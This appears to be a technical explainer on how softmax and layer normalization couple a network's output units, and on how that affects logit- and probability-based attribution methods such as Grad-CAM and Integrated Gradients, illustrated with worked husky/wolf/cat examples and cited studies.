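# How softmax and layer normalization distort explanations of individual output units

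## How softmax and layer normalization make output units depend on each other

In a neural network that recognizes images or predicts text, an output unit is one entry in the last vector the network computes. It stands for one class, such as "husky", or for one token, which is a word or piece of a word in a language model's vocabulary. An image classifier may have a thousand output units, and the larger language models in the technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have 250,624.

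To explain why a network gave a certain answer, people usually start with one of its output units. Attribution methods assign each input feature, or each component inside the network, a share of the unit's score. Activation maximization searches for an input that makes the unit as active as possible. Both approaches treat the value of the "husky" unit, for example, as information about huskies alone.

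Most classifiers and language models end with softmax, a function that turns the output scores into probabilities and makes every probability depend on every score. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models, also apply layer normalization just before they compute the scores. This divides an internal vector by a measure of its own size, so the contribution of any one part of the network depends on the contributions of all the others. Engineers use both operations mostly because they help with training, but they make explanations of individual outputs ambiguous. In an image classifier, for example, "evidence for husky" can have several meanings, and the same photograph may provide such evidence under one meaning but not under another.

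### From logits to probabilities

The score of an output unit before softmax is its logit, which can be any real number. Softmax exponentiates all the logits and divides each result by their sum. With z_c for the logit of class c and p_c for its probability,

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)).

The results are all positive and add up to one.

A classifier with three classes, husky, wolf and cat, might give a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax divides their exponentials, 7.389, 2.718 and 1, by their sum, 11.107, which gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Lowering only the wolf logit by 1 reduces the sum to 9.389 and raises the husky probability to 0.787, although the husky logit is still 2.

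The derivative of softmax gives the strength of this cross-influence. Write S for the sum of the exponentials. If the logit that changes is the class's own, both numerator and denominator move, and the quotient rule gives

∂p_c/∂z_c = exp(z_c)/S − exp(z_c)²/S² = p_c(1 − p_c).

If it is the logit of some other class i, only the denominator moves:

∂p_c/∂z_i = −exp(z_c)exp(z_i)/S² = −p_c p_i.

One formula covers both cases, ∂p_c/∂z_i = p_c(δ_ic − p_i), where δ_ic is 1 if i = c and 0 otherwise. Lerma and Lucas (2023) start from this formula in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, which compares attributions computed before and after softmax.

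For the photograph, the husky probability changes at a rate of 0.223 per unit of the husky logit, −0.163 per unit of the wolf logit and −0.060 per unit of the cat logit. So the wolf logit has almost three quarters as much influence on the husky probability as the husky logit does. This ratio is the wolf's share of all the probability that is not on husky (0.245 out of 0.335), so it would be exactly one in a classifier with only two classes. These rates hold only for small steps, because they change as the logits change. Lowering the wolf logit by a full unit adds 0.122 to the husky probability rather than 0.163.

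### Shift invariance

The three rates in the example add up to zero, as they do for any set of logits, because the probabilities add up to one. Raising all the logits by the same amount therefore has no effect on any probability. This holds for steps of any size, because adding t to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(t), which cancels. This property is called shift invariance.

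The amount t must be the same for all classes but may differ between inputs. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) describe an easy way for this to happen. A network typically computes each logit by multiplying each entry of its last internal vector by a learned weight for that class and adding up the products. Adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights shifts all logits equally, by an amount that depends on the internal vector and therefore on the input, but changes no probabilities. People can use this freedom to tamper with explanations built on logits without changing any prediction.

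The probabilities determine the difference between any two logits, since log(p_husky/p_wolf) = z_husky − z_wolf, but they don't determine the logits' common level. Lerma and Lucas work through the extreme case of an input feature that raises every logit at the same rate K. Because K can be any number, the feature can look arbitrarily important to the husky logit even though it has no effect on the husky probability.

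Multiplying the logits, unlike shifting them, scales the differences between them. Doubling 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the husky probability from 0.665 to 0.867.

### What "evidence for husky" can mean

Suppose putting a collar on the dog lowers the wolf logit by 1 and leaves the husky logit unchanged. An explanation of the husky logit then assigns the collar no attribution, although anyone trying to tell a husky from a wolf would surely count it as evidence for husky.

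If a feature that huskies and wolves share, such as pointed ears, raises both logits by 1, an explanation of the husky logit attributes an increase of 1 to the ears. But the husky probability rises only from 0.665 to 0.705. The wolf probability also rises slightly, and the cat probability falls from 0.090 to 0.035 to offset both gains. The odds of husky over wolf stay at 2.7 to 1 because the ears raise both logits equally.

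| Change to the logits (2, 1, 0) | Husky logit | Husky probability | Odds, husky to wolf | Odds, husky to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.665 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Wolf down by 1 | 2 | 0.787 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Husky and wolf up by 1 | 3 | 0.705 | 2.7 | 20.1 |
| Husky up by 1 | 3 | 0.844 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| All three up by 1 | 3 | 0.665 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

Absolute and relative evidence are mixed up here. Absolute evidence concerns how well the input fits a class regardless of the other classes, and relative evidence concerns how much better it fits that class than the others. On the natural reading of the logits, the ears are absolute evidence for husky but don't favor husky over wolf, while the collar is only relative evidence.

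Softmax gives the same probabilities when all logits shift by the same amount, so the probabilities alone cannot show which logits a feature changed. Suppose the logits for husky, wolf and cat are 2, 1 and 0. A feature that raises husky and wolf by 1 makes them 3, 2 and 0. Subtracting 1 from all three leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives 2, 1 and −1, which are the original logits with cat lowered by 1. A feature that raises both canine logits therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as one that lowers the cat logit. Likewise, if the collar lowers wolf by 1, the probabilities change just as they would if it raised husky and cat by 1.

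Softmax probabilities therefore express only relative evidence. Suppose the classifier is given a picture of a lorry, which fits none of the classes, and all three logits are very low, at −8, −9 and −10. The husky probability is 0.665, exactly as for the photograph of the dog. Shift invariance leaves the common level of the logits undetermined, so although the logits differ between the two pictures, a low logit need not mean a poor fit.

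### From the residual stream to the logits

In a transformer the dependence between units begins one step before softmax. Each layer of a transformer computes an output and adds it to a running sum, the residual stream. After the last layer the network normalizes this sum and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which holds one list of weights per token and produces one logit per token. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026) has the whole sequence in one line of notation:

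logits = Norm(x) · W,

where x is the residual stream after the last layer and W the unembedding. Softmax then yields the probabilities for the next token. Since the residual stream has the same width at every depth, researchers can also take it from an intermediate layer, apply the final normalization and the unembedding to it, and read off a provisional prediction. This technique is the logit lens.

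Some of the newest models modify the running sum. In the plain version, every layer's output enters with the same weight, so the sum grows with depth and the share of any single layer shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes. One remedy, attention residuals, uses a weighted sum instead, with weights the network computes by a softmax over the earlier layers' outputs. The Yandex model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses this method, as does Moonshot's large open-weight model Kimi K3, according to Raschka in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams, which a small matrix mixes at every layer. In such networks, the weight of a component's output at the end of the network depends on the input, even before any final normalization.

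### Layer normalization and the length of the vector

Layer normalization works on one vector at a time. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries from each of them, which centres the vector, then divides by their standard deviation σ, and finally multiplies each entry by a learned weight γ and adds a learned bias β:

LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β, with σ = √(mean of (x_i − μ)² + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network computes the divisor σ, called the normalization scale, separately for every input and, in a language model, for every position in the text.

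RMSNorm is a simpler variant of layer normalization that omits the centring and the bias. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries instead of by σ. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, while classical vision transformers have kept layer normalization. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) state in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that their 400-billion-parameter model uses RMSNorm for the final normalization, directly before the unembedding (also called the language modeling head). *K2-Horizon* says RMSNorm is popular because it performs comparably to layer normalization with less computation.

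Neither version preserves the length of its input. Multiplying x by a positive number a scales the mean, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels in the quotient. (When the formula includes ε, the cancellation is slightly inexact, but this matters only for vectors close to zero.) An RMS-normalized vector with d entries has length √d before the learned weights are applied. The logits therefore depend on the direction of the residual stream and not on its length. If a weak fit to every class showed up as a short residual vector, the final normalization would erase that absolute evidence before the logits are computed, though the network could still express it through the vector's direction.

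This scale invariance constrains gradients, on which many attribution methods rely. Let f be any quantity computed from the normalized vector, such as the husky logit. Then f(ax) = f(x) for every positive a, so the derivative of f(ax) with respect to a is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at a = 1 is the inner product x · ∇f(x), so the gradient is perpendicular to x. Centring removes any constant added to every entry of x, so the gradient is also perpendicular to the vector whose entries are all 1. It is therefore perpendicular to the centred input, which is x minus a multiple of that vector. RMSNorm does not centre its input, so its gradient is only guaranteed to be perpendicular to x.

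A component whose output points exactly along the existing residual stream has no effect on any logit, even if the output is large. The gradient correctly reflects this, but the result will seem strange to anyone who judges a component's importance by how much it adds in the stream's own direction.

The derivative of RMSNorm also shows how one entry affects another. With v for the root mean square and y = x/v for the normalized vector,

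∂y_j/∂x_i = (δ_ij − y_i y_j/d)/v.

The formula closely resembles the derivative of softmax. Its first term is the direct effect of an entry on itself, and its second term, which contains a product of two outputs, spreads the effect of each entry over all the others. The cross-term is always negative in softmax, but here its sign depends on the signs of the two entries.

A residual stream with two entries shows this effect. After RMSNorm, the first entry is the husky logit and the second is the wolf logit. If the stream is (1, 1), its root mean square is 1, so both logits are 1. If a component then adds 6 to the second entry, the stream becomes (1, 7), its root mean square rises to 5, and the logits become 0.2 for husky and 1.4 for wolf. The husky logit falls by four fifths even though the component added nothing to the husky entry. Without RMSNorm, the husky logit would not depend on the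 wolf entry and would have stayed at 1, though softmax would still have lowered the husky probability.

Some designs limit this coupling. Four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* use a grouped RMSNorm, which splits the vector into two or four blocks and divides each by its own root mean square. This was meant to stabilize training. In a vector of 8,192 entries, a single normalized entry can reach about 90, and smaller groups lower that maximum. With grouping, each normalized entry depends only on the size of its own block, but a logit that draws on all the blocks still depends on all their sizes.

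Batch normalization, an older method common in image classifiers, does not make units depend on each other once training is over. During training it centres and rescales each unit using statistics from a batch of examples. Afterwards the network uses stored averages that are the same for every input, so each unit undergoes a fixed multiplication and addition, which engineers can merge into the neighbouring layer. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that layer normalization can be only partly merged. Its centring, weights and biases can move into the neighbouring layers, but the division cannot, because the divisor depends on the current input. Through that divisor, nearly every component affects nearly every later one. Researchers who want to credit single components often freeze the scale at its value for the input they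 are studying, which makes the step linear but introduces an error.

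## Explaining the logit, whose zero point is arbitrary

Most heatmaps for image classifiers start from a logit. They use its gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes with each pixel or internal activation, and colour the regions where it changes most. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) argued from shift invariance alone that such a map may be unrelated to how the network classifies the image.

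### The argument

People who interpret a classifier through the gradient of a logit assume that the gradient carries information about the probabilities the classifier assigns. If so, two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every image should get the same explanation. But shift invariance lets anyone add any function g of the image x to every logit without changing a probability:

z̃_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x).

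The gradient of each logit then changes from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g, and g can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

In an extreme case, g can be chosen to subtract the husky logit from every logit, so that 2, 1 and 0 become 0, −1 and −2. The husky unit then outputs zero for every image, so its gradient is zero everywhere and its heatmap is blank, yet the network recognizes huskies exactly as well as before. Statisticians do this deliberately when they fit a logistic regression with a reference class.

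In a real network, the choice of g is slightly more limited than in the formula. If only the last layer's weights change, g must be linear in the last internal vector (plus a constant), though an extra connection from elsewhere in the network gets around this limit. Very large shifts can also cause rounding errors. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The top class should get a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128, it gets 0.091. With logits of 0.5 and 0, the problem would not arise. Moderate shifts avoid this problem and are enough to change a heatmap.

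The requirement that equal predictions get equal explanations is fairly mild, because it applies only when the predictions are exactly equal. A stricter version, in which nearly equal predictions must get nearly equal explanations, would rule out gradients taken after softmax too, even though adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, rapidly oscillating term, ε sin(mx), to the training loss, which for a classifier is usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope with respect to a pixel can change by as much as 1.

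### A heatmap that moves to the corner

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network of this kind. They took VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and looked at its last pooling layer, where a coarse grid of positions covers the whole image and each position has many channels. They added up the activations of all channels at the top-left position, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit:

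t = 10 · Σ_k A_00k,

where A_00k is the activation of channel k at that position. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image.

Lerma and Lucas then applied Grad-CAM, a popular method that marks the regions supporting a class by using the gradient of a score with respect to a convolutional layer's activations. In the original network, the heatmap for "soccer ball" marked the ball. In the altered network, the heatmap of the logit moved to the upper left corner. It stayed there when they computed it for a different class ("maze", for which the original network marked the lines on the grass), and a picture of a dog gave the same result. The heatmaps of the probabilities did not move in any of these cases. The algebra guarantees that the probability heatmaps cannot change, and these few pictures are enough to show that an easy alteration can ruin the logit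 heatmaps.

Lerma and Lucas distinguish this from the "Clever Hans" effect, in which a classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark that appears on all the training photographs of horses. In that case, a heatmap that marks the watermark is correct and reveals a fault in the classifier. The altered VGG19 has no such fault. Someone who sees only the logit heatmap cannot tell the two cases apart, and a shift could also hide a real watermark effect, as the blank husky heatmap shows.

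Further training does not undo the alteration. The slope of the usual loss with respect to the logit of class i is p_i − q_i, where q_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The added amount t moves all logits together, so its slope is the sum of these differences, which is 1 − 1 = 0. No error signal reaches the added connection, and each original weight receives the same update as it would without it. Training the altered network from scratch would also produce the same weights as the original, given the same initial weights. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) notes that the curvature of the loss along this direction is also zero, so optimizers that use curvature get no signal from it either. This holds for any loss that depends only on the probabilities.

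### The function or the network that computes it

One could reject the requirement that equal predictions get equal explanations. The altered VGG19 does contain a connection from the corner to the soccer-ball unit, so a heatmap that marks the corner describes that unit correctly. An engineer studying how this particular network computes its logits may want to see the connection, even though an equivalent network lacks it.

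Lee and Kondor defend the requirement with a thought experiment about two language models that give identical outputs for all inputs, so that anything one can infer from one model's behavior, one can also infer from the other's. They still allow a tool to read a network's internal vectors, provided that every equivalent network has a counterpart of the tool that gives the same results. The difference between the husky and wolf logits meets this requirement, but "the logit of the husky unit" doesn't, because it refers to different functions in equivalent networks.

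The engineer is right that a logit explanation can still be valid as a description of a unit. But most people look at a heatmap to learn why the network chose a class, and the connection is irrelevant to that choice because softmax cancels everything it adds. The connection matters only if another program uses the logits directly.

### Why ordinary logit gradients look sensible

If a logit's gradient can be anything, it is odd that heatmaps of ordinary networks so often mark the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation starts from a different reading of the logits. With S(x) again standing for the sum of the exponentials, taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

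z_c(x) = log p_c(x) + log S(x).

The probabilities fix the first term completely. A common shift g changes only the second.

Suppose exp(z_c(x)), divided by a constant, is the probability density of drawing image x together with class c. Bayes' rule then gives back exactly the softmax formula for the probability of the class given the image. So every softmax classifier contains an implicit model of the images themselves. Up to constants, log S(x) is the log-density of the image regardless of its class, and if all classes are equally common, z_c(x) is the log-density of the image among images of class c. The logit's gradient then points towards changes that would make the image more typical of huskies. (On this reading, activation maximization is a search for the peaks of the implicit density.)

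This interpretation would make the logit a measure of absolute evidence, but the implicit density is as arbitrary as the logits. Adding g(x) to every logit multiplies the density by exp(g(x)) and leaves the classifier unchanged. The interpretation is therefore useful only if the implicit densities of trained networks happen to resemble the true distribution of images. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that they do, and that this is why the gradients look sensible.

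They tested a consequence of this idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, by making the implicit density better or worse and checking what happened to the gradients. To improve it they used score matching, which trains the gradient of a model's log-density to match that of the true distribution. One cannot compute the true gradient, but the mismatch equals, up to a constant, the average of

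trace(∇²z_c) + ½‖∇z_c‖².

The trace is the sum of the logit's second derivatives. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, so they estimated it from the average rise in the logit when they added a little random noise to the image. Penalizing this rise discourages the network from assigning noisy images a higher density than real ones. They also tried the opposite, "anti-score-matching", which rewarded a large trace, up to a limit. In another network, they penalized only the squared length of the gradient.

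All four networks were 18-layer ResNets. To judge the implicit densities, Srinivas and Fleuret changed random inputs step by step to raise a class's logit. They then checked how often a separately trained classifier recognized the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
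| Penalty on gradient length | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient penalty worked better than score matching, although it is not designed to model the images. Score matching was also sensitive to its settings. Of the 20 combinations in a later sweep, the best reached 85.64% with an accuracy of 75.37%, but seven did worse than ordinary training on the generated images.

To test the gradients as explanations, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean pixel value and measured how well the network still classified the images. If the gradients identify unimportant pixels, accuracy should stay high. Measuring the change in the logit instead, as some researchers do, would test the implicit density rather than the classifier. The score-matched and gradient-penalized networks did best and the anti-score-matched network did worst. These networks also differ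 in how much accuracy they lose when pixels are replaced, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test using only the ordinary network to classify the images, but choosing the pixels with each of the four networks' gradients in turn. The same networks' gradients did best and worst.

So the gradients of two other networks predicted the ordinary network's behavior better than its own gradients did. This fits the idea that a good-looking gradient map shows where the features of a class usually lie in images. It is some evidence against reading the map as a record of what one particular network used.

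The experiments support a link between the implicit density and the quality of the gradients, but they don't isolate the effect of the logits' common level, because the penalties also changed the classifiers. Score matching, for example, lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points. The experiments also don't explain the ordinary network, which assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit density was poor in at least that respect. Srinivas and Fleuret say they don't know why ordinary training should produce a good implicit density, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favor short gradients. They advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients or, failing that, to use them only on networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

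Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a later explanation that does not rely on the implicit density. They consider the directions in which a realistic image can change and still look realistic. They prove that, for very small disturbances, a network's gradient lies along these directions to exactly the extent that the network ignores changes in all other directions. They also show that an ideal classifier, which uses the true distribution of each class, has gradients confined to the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. Both results apply to the gradients of probabilities, which do not change when the same quantity is added to every logit.

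They compared classifiers' gradients with those of diffusion models, which are trained to generate images. As they trained the classifiers to be more robust to small disturbances, the resemblance grew, peaked, and then declined along with accuracy. Networks with little or no robustness training were accurate, but their gradients did not look like anything a person would recognize. This leaves less of the puzzle to explain, because plain pixel gradients of ordinary networks are often quite noisy, and the ones that look best come from networks with special training.

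### What ordinary training does to the common level

One defense of logit explanations is that harmful shifts don't occur in practice, since nobody adds a corner detector to an ordinary network. Lerma and Lucas think such a shift could conceivably arise by accident, because the loss doesn't prevent it, but they don't report finding one.

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied what the common level contains in trained networks. They trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from the logits of ImageNet classifiers, then added a constant to all the logits and observed how the reconstructions changed. For a ResNet-152 trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, shifts of up to 0.3 in either direction mainly changed contrast and sharpness, with small effects on shape. In one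 hockey scene, three players merged into one. The effect was weaker for an ordinary ResNet-152 and mostly changed color.

Conversely, Teterwak and colleagues changed the brightness of real photographs and fitted the shift, common to all the logits, that best restored their original values. This shift increased steadily with brightness in the robust network, but rose and then fell in the ordinary one. Sharpening the photographs also changed the shift in both networks, far more in the robust one. The loss does not reward a network for encoding brightness this way, and they attribute the pattern to a bias of the training procedure.

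The defence is about half right. The common level in these networks follows properties of the photograph that favor no class over another, rather than being random noise or designed to mislead. A logit heatmap may mark a region partly because that region makes the whole picture brighter or sharper.

### Fixing the zero point

The simplest way to remove the ambiguity is to centre the logits by subtracting their mean from each one, which works on any trained network. Adding the same amount to every logit raises the mean by that amount, so the shift cancels, and two classifiers with the same probabilities always have the same centred logits. Grad-CAM applied to the centred logits of the altered VGG19 would not be affected by the added corner connection.

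Centring makes the logit unique but does not make it a measure of absolute evidence. The photograph of the dog and the picture of the lorry, whose logits were all lower by 10, both have centred logits of 1, 0 and −1. The mean is also only one possible reference point. Any weighted average of the logits would cancel the shift, provided the weights add up to one and are the same in every equivalent network. The plain mean compares husky with all classes equally, including those that are implausible for this picture.

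Some training methods centre the logits as a side effect. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Each entry of the last internal vector has one weight to each class. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural Mechanics* that the sum of these weights stays constant under gradient descent with very small steps, because the class gradients cancel. With a weight decay of λ, the sum shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt), whatever the data, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Measurements on a VGG-16 network during 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet matched this prediction closely. Once the sums for all entries, and the sum of the biases, reach zero, the mean logit is zero for every image.

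At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the sums take 100,000 steps to fall to 37% of their initial value, but they start out small. If the initial weights are random and independent with mean zero, the average of 1,000 of them is typically about 3% as large as a single weight. The raw logits should therefore be fairly close to the centred ones in image classifiers trained by plain gradient descent, which is probably the best argument for explaining the raw logits.

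It does not carry over to language models, which engineers usually train with the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's past gradients, so steps that would have cancelled across tokens no longer do. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters and found that at high learning rates the mean logit drifted far from zero. Weight decay reduced the drift only slightly. They fix this by subtracting the average of all tokens' unembedding weights from each token's weights after every training step. This keeps the mean logit at exactly zero without changing the probabilities or the training of the rest of the network. They wanted to prevent rounding errors, but the method also removes the ambiguity when explaining the logits.

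Many language models, including OLMo 2 and Chameleon, use a penalty called z-loss instead. It adds

λ (log S)², usually with λ = 0.0001,

to the loss. The penalty is tiny, but it is the only term that depends on the common level, so nothing opposes it. It would also give further training a reason to counteract the addition to VGG19, because its slope with respect to t is 2λ log S, which is zero only when log S is.

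When z-loss brings log S to zero, each logit equals the logarithm of its probability, but the mean logit need not be zero. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the penalty is close to zero if every logit is −10.8, but also if one logit is zero and all the others are extremely negative. On the density reading, a constant log S means that all inputs are equally likely, so z-loss removes the information that was supposed to make logits measures of absolute evidence. The penalty also acts only during training, so it doesn't guarantee that log S stays near zero on unusual inputs.

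These conventions can disagree about which feature matters more, as the collar and the ears from the husky example show:

| Change to the logits (2, 1, 0) | Raw husky logit | Centred husky logit | Husky logit with log S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.00 | −0.41 |
| Collar: wolf down by 1 | 2 | 1.33 | −0.24 |
| Ears: husky and wolf up by 1 | 3 | 1.33 | −0.35 |
| All three up by 1 | 3 | 1.00 | −0.41 |

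The raw logit gives all the credit to the ears. Centring the logits splits the credit equally between the ears and the collar, and setting log S to zero gives the collar almost three times as much as the ears.

Google's Gemma 2 passes each score through the function 30 · tanh(score/30) before softmax, which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Adding the same constant to every score before this function can therefore change the predictions. For example, scores of 30 and 20 come out 5.4 apart, but if 25 is first subtracted from both, they come out 9.9 apart. Small shifts near zero have little effect because the function is almost a straight line there. A high common level need not mean that the input fits any class well, since it brings the probabilities closer together.

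## Explaining the probability, which also depends on rival classes

Heatmaps of probabilities and of centred logits both avoid the logit's arbitrary zero point. Lerma and Lucas prefer probabilities for two further reasons, both of which come from how classifiers learn.

### What the training loss depends on

Lerma and Lucas argue against treating the logits as a classifier's real output and softmax as a convenient way to display them. They say such a classifier would need a loss that compares its logits with target logits, and they know of none in use. Machine-learning libraries offer a loss that accepts logits, but it applies softmax internally before the comparison.

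Their other reason is that a single probability captures the whole effect of a feature on the loss. If c is the correct class, the loss L is −log p_c, and an input feature x changes it at the rate

∂L/∂x = −(1/p_c) · ∂p_c/∂x.

The same rate written with logits is

∂L/∂x = −Σ_i (δ_ic − p_i) · ∂z_i/∂x,

which requires the gradients of all the logits. In the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 for husky, wolf and cat, suppose that x measures how visible the dog's collar is, and that it lowers the wolf logit at a rate of 1. The gradient of the husky logit is then zero. The husky probability rises at a rate of 0.163, and dividing this by 0.665 gives 0.245, which is exactly how fast the loss falls.

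This argument works only when the class to be explained is the correct one. If the network classifies a husky as a wolf, the loss depends on the husky probability, but the user probably wants to know why the network predicted wolf. Lerma and Lucas exclude wrong predictions to avoid confusing the network's errors with the explanation's. The argument also supports explaining the logarithm of the probability at least as strongly as explaining the probability itself, because the loss is the negative of that logarithm.

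### Whether Integrated Gradients must use probabilities

Lerma and Lucas make a stronger claim about Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. It averages the gradient of a score F along the way and multiplies the average for each pixel by the change in that pixel:

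IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. According to Lerma and Lucas, the method would stop being model-agnostic if F were a logit, so it is "bound to use post-softmax scores only".

The claim is based on an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive equal attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines it as requiring attributions to depend only on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs. But the axiom doesn't specify whether the output is the probability or the logit. The original and the altered VGG19 compute the same probabilities but different logits, so their different logit attributions violate the axiom only if the probability counts as the output.

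Sundararajan and colleagues define F as a function with values between 0 and 1, which suits probabilities, but they prove completeness for any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere. Other researchers routinely apply integrated gradients to logits. So the axiom doesn't require probabilities, although someone who already thinks that equal predictions should have equal explanations has good reason to use them.

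The baseline gives a more practical reason for explaining the probability. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score close to zero, so that the attributions add up to the score itself rather than to a difference between two scores. A husky probability near zero means that the network detects no husky, whereas a logit of zero has no particular meaning. Adding a function g of the image to every logit also changes the sum of the attributions by g(x) − g(x′), and this change is divided among the pixels.

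### Credit for suppressing a rival

Because the husky probability depends on all the logits, a feature can get credit for husky without raising the husky logit, as the collar does by lowering the wolf logit. A feature can also raise the husky logit and still count against husky. If thick fur adds 1 to the husky logit and 2 to the wolf logit, the original logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 3, 3 and 0, and the husky probability falls from 0.665 to 0.488. If having four legs raises all three logits equally, it gets no credit. Lerma and Lucas consider this correct, since such a feature doesn't influence the classification. That is right for relative evidence, but someone looking for absolute evidence would expect the legs and the fur to count in favor of husky.

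The dependence on rival classes can be useful when a picture contains two objects. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, applied Grad-CAM to a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The heatmap for the tiger cat logit also highlighted the dog, but the heatmap for the tiger cat probability did not. The probability heatmap is a weighted difference between the heatmap for the tiger cat logit and the heatmaps for the other classes' logits.

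### Small gradients in confident predictions

The husky probability p changes with the husky logit at the rate p(1 − p). This rate falls from 0.223 at p = 0.665 to 0.0099 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999, a drop of more than 2,000-fold. The influence of the rival logits shrinks too, because it is proportional to their probabilities, which sum to 1 − p. The gradient is also tiny for a very unlikely class.

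The small gradients have little effect on a single heatmap, because software usually rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, which cancels any factor that all pixels share. They matter more when someone averages attributions over many images, since the most confident predictions then contribute almost nothing. Rounding can also reduce them to zero. In one of Cai's examples, a ResNet-18 recognized an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit heatmap marked the animal correctly, but the probability heatmap failed to highlight it. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, such a probability rounds to exactly 1, so p(1 − p) becomes zero.

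Rescaling doesn't help if the network's response has flattened before softmax. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) studied a photograph that the Inception network classified as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradients had highlighted pixels that were unnecessary for the prediction.

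They then took 30 random images and increased the brightness of each from zero to its normal value. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, even when its final value was well below 1. For most images, this happened at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too, so explaining the logit instead of the probability removes only the flattening that softmax adds.

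### Integrating along a path

Integrated Gradients is meant to solve this problem. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives x no credit. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying its average, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1.

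Suppose a softmax classifier has only two classes, and the wolf logit stays at 0 along the path while the husky logit climbs steadily from −6 to 9.21. The husky probability rises from 0.0025 to 0.9999. At the end of the path, its slope with respect to the husky logit is only 0.0001, but completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the total change in probability, 0.997. This is why Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for path methods, though they concede that Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a single input, may do better with logits.

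Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so a flat stretch of the path can still distort individual ones. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, using the logits of three ImageNet classifiers. They split each path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, which in Inception-v3 was on average 28% of the way along. The remaining 72% of the path accounts for only a tenth of the total credit, yet its attribution vector was about 2.5 times as long as that of the first part. For ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the ratio was between 1.7 and 1.8.

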